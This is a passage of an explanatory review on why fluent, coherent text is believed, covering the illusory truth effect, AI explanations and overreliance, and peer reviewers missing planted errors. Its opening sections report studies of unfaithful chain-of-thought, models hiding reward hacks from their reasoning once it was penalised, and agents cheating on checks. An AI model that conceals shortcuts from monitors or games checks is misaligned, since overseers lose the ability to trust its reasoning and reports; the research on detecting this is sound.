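Researchers can't easily observe how a model reaches its answer, so they look for indirect signs. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes several methods. In one experiment on Claude models, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a supposedly essential step has changed, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Another method adds a hint to the question, such as a user's suggested answer. A model that switches to the suggested answer without mentioning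 the hint has left out something that influenced it. Three reasoning models tested this way, including DeepSeek-R1, gave substantially more faithful accounts of their reasoning than non-reasoning models did, but the test used only one kind of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Suppose a model is asked whether river A is longer than river B and, in a separate conversation, whether B is longer than A. It says yes both times and gives a sensible argument for each answer. At least one argument is wrong, and the model may have been inclined to say yes before it started reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models for such contradictions on standard questions. Thinking models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

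Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that fools the scoring system. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

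If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Most hacks were still mentioned at the end, so the reasoning remained useful, but reasoning that didn't mention a hack had become weaker evidence that the model had done the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

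Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Both trends suggest that written reasoning will become less informative as models improve.

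### Retrieval, code and checkable answers

Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents and uses them in its answer, is one of several methods that give the model something other than its own text to be consistent with. The documents can support statements about earlier research. But Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers models that search, and a test that rewards guessing will still reward it when the search finds nothing. A search also cannot find the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The fake papers in *TAB-AUDIT*, for example, cited real research but reported invented results.

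Running code is a better way to check claims that a computer can settle. GPT-4 could have found that 10,733 is prime by running a few lines of code. An AI agent that runs a computational experiment can likewise report what happened, but it still has to put the right number in the right sentence. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were failures to do this.

A stronger model can also help a weaker one make fewer false claims. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust a smaller model's word choices as it wrote, which removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. This method can't improve the strongest model available, because there is no stronger one to guide it.

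Developers can also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and reward only correct answers, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. However, Nam and colleagues found that ordinary training of this kind did not stop models from repeating mistakes in a conversation. When the researchers added conversations with deliberate mistakes to the training, results in such conversations improved by 43–60%, so models can learn to depart from what came before.

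A model may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often AI agents did this in 25 scenarios tested by the safety company Gray Swan. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently make this kind of cheating rare, at least in the situations Gray Swan tested. Training a model in the same way to report clinical trials truthfully seems harder, because a program cannot check whether the patients existed.

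## Why do readers take coherent, easily read text to be true?

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. They also grow more confident in an account when its parts fit together, even if the parts add no new evidence. These two effects can occur separately. Repeating the conclusion of the invented drug trial would make it easier to take in without changing the story, while adding the enzyme would improve the story but might make the abstract harder to read.

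In ordinary reading, coherence and ease often occur together. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that a coherent argument is easier to follow. People are more sensitive to a feeling of ease than to its source, so someone who finds a paper easy to read may not know whether the reason is a good argument, familiar claims or clear type.

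### Repetition and legible print

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and in experiments they usually increase it by repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, give two examples: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and a statement that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947, which is two years too early. In three sessions, two weeks apart, the students rated how certain they were that each statement was true, and some statements appeared in all three sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements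 rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

People tend to rate a statement as truer after it is repeated, which is called the illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined the early experiments and distinguished two ways of measuring the effect. Ratings of the same statement rise by an average of 0.39 standard deviations after repetition. When repeated statements are compared with new ones, the difference is 0.53 standard deviations.

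These figures were probably somewhat too high, because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found an effect of 0.37, which is small but clearly not zero.

A repeated statement doesn't need the same wording to seem truer. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between exact repetition and paraphrase, although few experiments had tested paraphrases. This matters for scientific papers, which usually state their main finding in the abstract, the results and the discussion. But most of the experiments used isolated trivia statements, and the effect was only 0.17 for news headlines.

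The effect also depends on whether people judge a statement's truth when they first encounter it. When they did, later repetition had an effect of only 0.10, which could be chance. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in settings with little and with much advertising. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, a general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Asking whether each claim is true therefore probably protects readers better than a general warning that papers can be wrong.

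The evidence that clear print makes statements seem true is much weaker. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in various colours on a white background. The students judged statements in blue or red, which were easy to read, to be true more often than chance. For statements in paler colours, their answers were at chance. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

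*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that could not reproduce an effect of colour contrast on truth judgments. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with those of earlier experiments, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

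A related idea was that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that 40 students did better on three trick questions when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues later pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no benefit (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015). Neat typesetting is therefore unlikely to be a major reason people believe a bad paper, and a hard-to-read font would not make them more critical of it.

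### Does knowledge protect against repetition?

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made them seem truer even to students who could correctly name the kilt. This challenged researchers' long-held assumption that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer.

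To explain this, they compared two models of how people judge a statement. In one, people search their memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, ease comes first, and a person who relies on it answers "true" without consulting memory at all. Let *K* be the probability that the search of memory succeeds, *F* the probability of relying on ease, and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when neither happens. The probability of wrongly calling a false statement true is then

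Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × (*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*)

Ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose a reader knows the answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. If ease has no influence, the reader accepts 10% of false statements. Now suppose repetition raises *F*, the chance of accepting a statement because it feels easy to read, from 0 to 0.2. The reader then accepts 12% of false statements if they check their knowledge first, but 28% if they respond to ease first.

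The models also differ in how repetition harms judgment. If readers rely on knowledge first, repetition changes only their decision criterion, or how readily they accept any statement, true or false. If they rely on ease first, repetition also reduces discriminability, or how well they tell true statements from false ones. In the example, the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false statements stays at 80 percentage points in the first model but shrinks to 64 in the second.

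The 2015 data fitted the ease-first model better, but the study had a design flaw. The researchers tested people's knowledge only after showing them the false statements. In *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, Fazio (2020) tested knowledge beforehand and still found the effect.

Newer work has made the conclusion less certain. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) ran three experiments in which they varied the share of true statements. The results suggested that repetition does make people worse at telling true statements from false ones. However, they could not reject the knowledge-first model when they assumed that people recognise true statements better than false ones.

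*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) supports the knowledge-first model more directly. In one experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible false ones and blatantly false ones. Repetition increased belief by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 standard deviations respectively. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model did not. Knowledge seems to give partial protection, mostly against obvious falsehoods. An invented recovery rate of 40% is not obviously false even to a specialist, so the specialist's knowledge probably gives little protection against it.

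### Accounts that hang together

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "illusion of validity" to the unwarranted confidence people feel when the information they have fits their conclusion well. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests were equally good predictors, but that the tests in only one of the two pairs were highly correlated with each other. People were more confident in predictions from the correlated pair.

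People predicting grades from two test scores should have been less confident when the tests were correlated. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.5 with grades. If the tests are uncorrelated with each other, together they account for 50% of the variation in grades. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, they account for only 28%, because the second test mostly repeats the first. But correlated tests usually give similar scores, and a student's grades seem easy to predict when the two scores are similar. The mistake is like counting a witness who copies another as a second witness. Ease of reading probably doesn't explain it, since two scores are about as easy to read whether or not they agree.

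Confidence can also be higher when people have heard less. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some participants one side's arguments in a legal dispute and gave others both sides'. Those who heard one side knew the other was missing and could easily have worked out its arguments, yet they were more confident and less accurate in predicting how a jury would decide than those who heard both. A paper is usually one-sided too, since its authors choose which results and objections to include.

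Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example of the conjunction fallacy is about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option only adds a detail to the first, so it cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it. The extra detail connects the job to the rest of the description, so the story makes more sense.

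Critics replied that people may not have understood the question as one about probability. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that the error rate fell from about 90% to about 20% when he asked how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. The wording evidently explains part of the original result, but not all of it. In a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) asked for numbers of people instead of probabilities and still found the effect for Linda, though not for a second character called James.

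In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors put the evidence together into a story about what happened, fill in the gaps from general knowledge, and choose the verdict that matches the story best. Jurors are more confident if the story covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie tested this with a summary of a murder trial. All the mock jurors heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence came either in the order of the events ("story order") or in the order the witnesses had testified. The table shows the percentage of mock jurors who voted to convict.

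| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The difference between 31% and 78% is very large for a change that added no evidence. When both sides or neither side used story order, the conviction rates were similar, so story order did not simply favour the prosecution. The experiment can't completely separate coherence from ease, because evidence in story order is also easier to follow and remember. The mock jurors also did not deliberate, so the difference could be smaller in a real trial.

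Coherence may explain part of the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues describe a theory in which a statement seems true if it activates many memories that fit together, and repetition strengthens the connections between them. This could be why repeating a statement's meaning works as well as repeating its words. Under this theory, ease of processing could also have an effect, and most of the experiments can't separate the two.

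### Explanations that look scientific

A text can also gain credibility from irrelevant material that looks like support. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. The bad ones only restated the finding. The researchers then made a second version of each explanation by adding an uninformative phrase about brain scans or brain areas.

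Eighty-one people without training in neuroscience rated how satisfying they found explanations, on a scale from −3 to +3. Bad explanations averaged −0.73 without irrelevant neuroscience and +0.16, or slightly satisfying, with it. Good explanations hardly gained from the addition, so irrelevant neuroscience made it harder to tell good explanations from bad ones.

This result has held up fairly well. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy*, combined 60 experiments and found a modest effect overall. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it than when they rated its credibility or gave a verdict as mock jurors. So people may enjoy a scientific-sounding explanation more than they believe it.

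Pictures of brains persuade readers much less than words about brains do. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers found the reasoning in an article more convincing when a brain image appeared beside it. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero.

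*The Nonsense Math Effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics makes research seem better. Eriksson took the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and made a version of each with an added sentence containing an equation unrelated to the research. Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees, recruited online, each rated the quality of both abstracts, one with the equation and one without. Among those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% gave the higher rating to the abstract with the equation, as did 73% of a smaller group from fields such as education. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did.

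This was one experiment, and some of the groups were small, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who cannot follow an equation has to take it on trust, and most equations in published research have a purpose.

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step account of how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for procedures and for the plots of films, so it is more than general overconfidence. People know whether they can name a capital city, but they may notice a gap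 in their understanding of a lock only when they try to explain it.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the finding to politics in 2013. They reported that trying to explain how a policy would work made people less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to replicate this in three preregistered experiments. People again reported less understanding after attempting an explanation, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

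The enzyme explanation may give a reader of the invented drug trial the same false sense of understanding. The reader can repeat that the drug blocks an enzyme and patients recover, without being able to say why blocking the enzyme should help. A reader who tried to write down the missing steps would notice the gap, but would still not know whether anyone had given the drug to a patient.

### Are experts less affected?

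Experts did better in some of these experiments. Weisberg and colleagues also tested 48 people with advanced training in neuroscience or a related field. Adding irrelevant neuroscience did not improve their ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. But 22 students in an introductory neuroscience course were just as impressed by it as people without training, even at the end of the course.

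The experts could recognise that this information was irrelevant, just as Eriksson's mathematicians and scientists could presumably see that the equation added nothing. Such knowledge doesn't necessarily make people less inclined to trust a good story. Tversky and Kahneman gave a longer version of the Linda problem to doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. Eighty-five per cent of them ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, about the same proportion as among students without such training.

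Expertise can even make people overconfident. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that people overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own university degree, apparently because they did not realise how much detail they had forgotten. Experts are therefore good judges of the parts of a paper that draw on knowledge they still have. But many papers combine several specialities, and outside their own, experts are in much the same position as Eriksson's readers from the humanities.

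### When is ease a reasonable guide to truth?

Relying on ease is not necessarily a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is justified if it leads to more true beliefs than false ones, and they use Bayes' theorem to work out when it does. The probability that a fluent statement is true is

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

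One argument for treating fluency as a sign of truth covers only statements a person has met before. It rests on the assumption that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent, or easy to process, whether it is true or false. The probability that a fluent statement is true then equals the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is above one half, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false.

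In one experiment, people accepted about 60% of repeated statements. If 90% of such statements are true, a person who accepts 60% of them at random will be right about 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). That is better than tossing a coin, but a person who accepted all of them would be right 90% of the time.

Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think most of the statements people come across are true. Speakers usually say what they believe. The Great Pyramid has only one correct height, but a huge number of wrong figures are possible, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Finally, true statements are consistent with one another, and people process words that belong together more easily than words that don't.

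The argument is sound within limits, but it depends almost entirely on the share of true statements. Under its assumptions, true and false statements that a person has met are equally likely to be fluent (a likelihood ratio of 1), so fluency cannot separate them. It only helps to tell familiar statements from the far larger number that nobody has ever asserted. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's article pointed out how much depends on which statements are included. If only 1 in 1,000 possible statements is true, and a third of the true ones but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent, then a true statement is over 300 times as likely to be fluent as a false one, but a fluent statement still has only about a 25% chance of being true.

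People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained participants on obviously true or false statements, with the false ones in clear print and the true ones in faint print. Afterwards, participants judged new statements true more often when the print was faint. The training also carried over to repetition, making familiar statements seem less true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the usual trust in ease was harder to reverse when the training used repetition, perhaps because people have learned over a lifetime that repeated statements are mostly true.

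This training worked because participants could tell at once which statements were false. Readers of scientific papers rarely get such feedback. Someone who believes a well-written paper may never learn that the trial it reports didn't take place, and will then count the paper as another case in which good writing came with true results.

Ease of reading becomes a bad guide to truth when most fluent statements are false. If only 30% were true, a reader who accepted 60% of them would be right 46% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Even when most fluent statements are true, ease is useless for comparing papers if false ones are as easy to read as true ones. Clear scientific prose used to be at least weak evidence that the writer knew the subject, but language models can make both clarity and coherence worthless as evidence. Readers should then judge a paper by its evidence and by how often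 papers of its kind turn out to be sound, and give no credit for the prose.

The pyramid argument also fails within a single paper. It depends on wrong figures varying between sources, so that none becomes familiar. But an author who invents a recovery rate of 40% can repeat it in the abstract, the results table and the discussion, and readers will see it as often as they would have seen the true rate.

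## Do AI explanations make people more confident than they should be?

People who read an AI system's explanation usually become more confident in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. There is much less evidence that explanations make them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in some experiments people got better at it.

### What models know and what users think they know

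A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's uncertainty users pick up from that text. In the first experiment, 122 people each read answers to 40 academic or trivia questions, along with the default explanations from older OpenAI and Google models, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

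Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75–78% of the time. People were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models therefore answered only 50–63% correctly, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at picking out the right answers.

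In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest responses had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident after longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

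The phrases about certainty were more useful. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, participants' confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. The participants' own answers didn't improve, because they didn't know enough to correct an answer they doubted.

### Accepting more answers, or judging them worse?

Like repetition, an explanation can change how readily a reader accepts answers (the decision criterion), how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones (discriminability), or both. An experiment can separate these effects only if it reports both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

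In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. They did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each of Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

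*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They were in five groups of 25, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1.

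| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| | Summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
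| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Explanations raised acceptance among Theta's readers by 11 percentage points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, so there is no sign that people became worse at telling them apart. Readers accepted more wrong answers than right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Given these increases in acceptance, readers with an explanation would judge more answers correctly than readers without one as long as the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. That figure treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but for a reviewer, accepting an unsound paper may be much worse than doubting a sound one.

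Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their acceptance rate was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the same gap as for people who saw arguments for and against. The gap was only 6 points for people who saw the answer alone. The groups were small enough that differences of a few points could be due to chance.

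More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they said the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They accepted 87% of those answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they said the reasoning had not helped, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

In the Theta experiment, sources improved people's judgement more than explanations did. People given links to sources accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the links were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers most of the way back up.

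### Do inconsistencies make readers more careful?

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half.

People accepted 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, 83% of those with consistent explanations, and 70% of those with inconsistent ones. A contradiction between the explanation and the answer therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but done little more.

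Contradictions can also prompt people to check an AI's answers. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. One noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds and got the right answer.

This is direct evidence that readers use consistency as a cue, but it is limited. The researchers did not create the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so we can't tell whether inconsistencies help people judge answers correctly or just make them reject more answers. The difference matters for scientific papers, where inconsistencies are common and a misprinted p-value does not make a conclusion false.

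### Detail and persuasion

The longer explanations in the quiz experiments also contained more detail, and a much larger project suggests that detail itself persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which 19 models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or simply be as persuasive as possible.

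The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.76, but this estimate was very uncertain (0.05 to 0.99).

Most of the claims were accurate, but some of the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use facts. Under this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy under the other instructions. False claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to more than nine.

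The extra persuasion seems to have come from the number of claims a model made, not from their being false. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. However, a writer who doesn't need evidence can easily make more claims. The models were also changing political opinions through conversation. A 200-word message from the same models was considerably less persuasive, and a scientific paper is more like that message than a conversation.

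### Where explanations helped

The clearest benefit comes from a test of logic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, which is better than the AI's own 60%. They agreed with more of its right answers (89% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%), so they were better at judging the answers, not just more trusting. But they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

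The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only at the last step.

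A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line against a verbal question. The comparison is imperfect because the written explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But if being able to check the argument is the reason, explanations should help more with a mathematical proof than with the invented drug trial.

Showing people arguments against an answer may also help. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. This fits the result of the older experiment on one-sided evidence in a legal dispute.

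### Doctors and scientists as readers

Most of the quiz experiments used people who could not easily check the answers, but wrong AI advice also affects experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Doctors whose GPT-4o recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. This trial tested wrong advice, not explanations. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

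*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors use cited evidence. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw an AI's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. They could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

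When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no cited passage supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small. The doctors rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

The doctors had some reason to trust citations, but apparent support was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Among the 192 questions that three doctors rated, a majority found support for 85% of the AI's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

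Experts who can look at the underlying evidence may do better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's predictions while examining tissue samples made errors by adopting a wrong prediction in only 0.2% of cases. This figure is low partly because the AI was rarely wrong. It made 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 cases, and pathologists made errors by adopting 12 of them, or one in ten.

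A peer reviewer usually has no tissue sample to examine and no independent answer to compare with the paper's, so a reviewer judging a reported recovery rate is in much the same position as the people who judged Theta's answers. We can therefore reasonably expect detail and apparent support to make reviewers more confident too. But reviewers have the job of looking for faults, and they have more time and knowledge than Theta's readers, who typically spent about a minute on each question, so we cannot tell from the quiz results how large the effect would be.

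*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to how scientists ordinarily read. In it, 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with a tool that matched each claim to evidence in the papers and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but they changed no more of the text and were just as confident in what they handed in.

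## How well do human peer reviewers tell sound papers from well-written ones?

Peer reviewers miss most of the serious errors in the papers they assess, including ones a careful reader could find in the text. Several research teams have measured this by planting errors in a manuscript, sending it to reviewers and counting how many they report.

### Planted errors

In a study published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues had 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* assess a report of a fictitious drug trial that contained 10 major and 13 minor deliberate errors. On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 15 reviewers who recommended accepting the paper found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for the 117 who recommended rejecting it.

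In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues published an experiment with reviewers for a medical journal, the *BMJ*. They took a paper that the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, about half of whom replied. They wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither affected the number of weaknesses the reviewers noticed, which averaged two out of eight.

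The largest experiment involved 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to the arms of the trial. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

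These figures are for single reviewers, but journals usually ask two or three. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, together they would find about six. But some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 15% chance of finding each of six hard ones. Each still finds 2.7 errors on average, but the three together find only about five, because they often find the same easy ones.

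All the planted errors were visible in the text, so reviewers would presumably be less likely to catch a made-up result that was consistent with the rest of the paper. Baxt's whole trial was made up, but he and his colleagues scored the reviewers only on the planted errors.

### Does training help?

The *BMJ* experiment also tested the effect of training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-taught package, and a control group received neither. In Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, the trained groups found about three of the nine major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.1 for the control group, but this benefit had disappeared six months later.

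Trained reviewers were also more willing to reject papers, with 84% and 92% of the two trained groups recommending rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. All three test papers were badly flawed, so rejecting more of them was an improvement, but a reviewer who rejected everything would also have been right every time. Without a sound paper in the test, we can't tell whether training made reviewers better at telling sound papers from flawed ones or partly just made them stricter.

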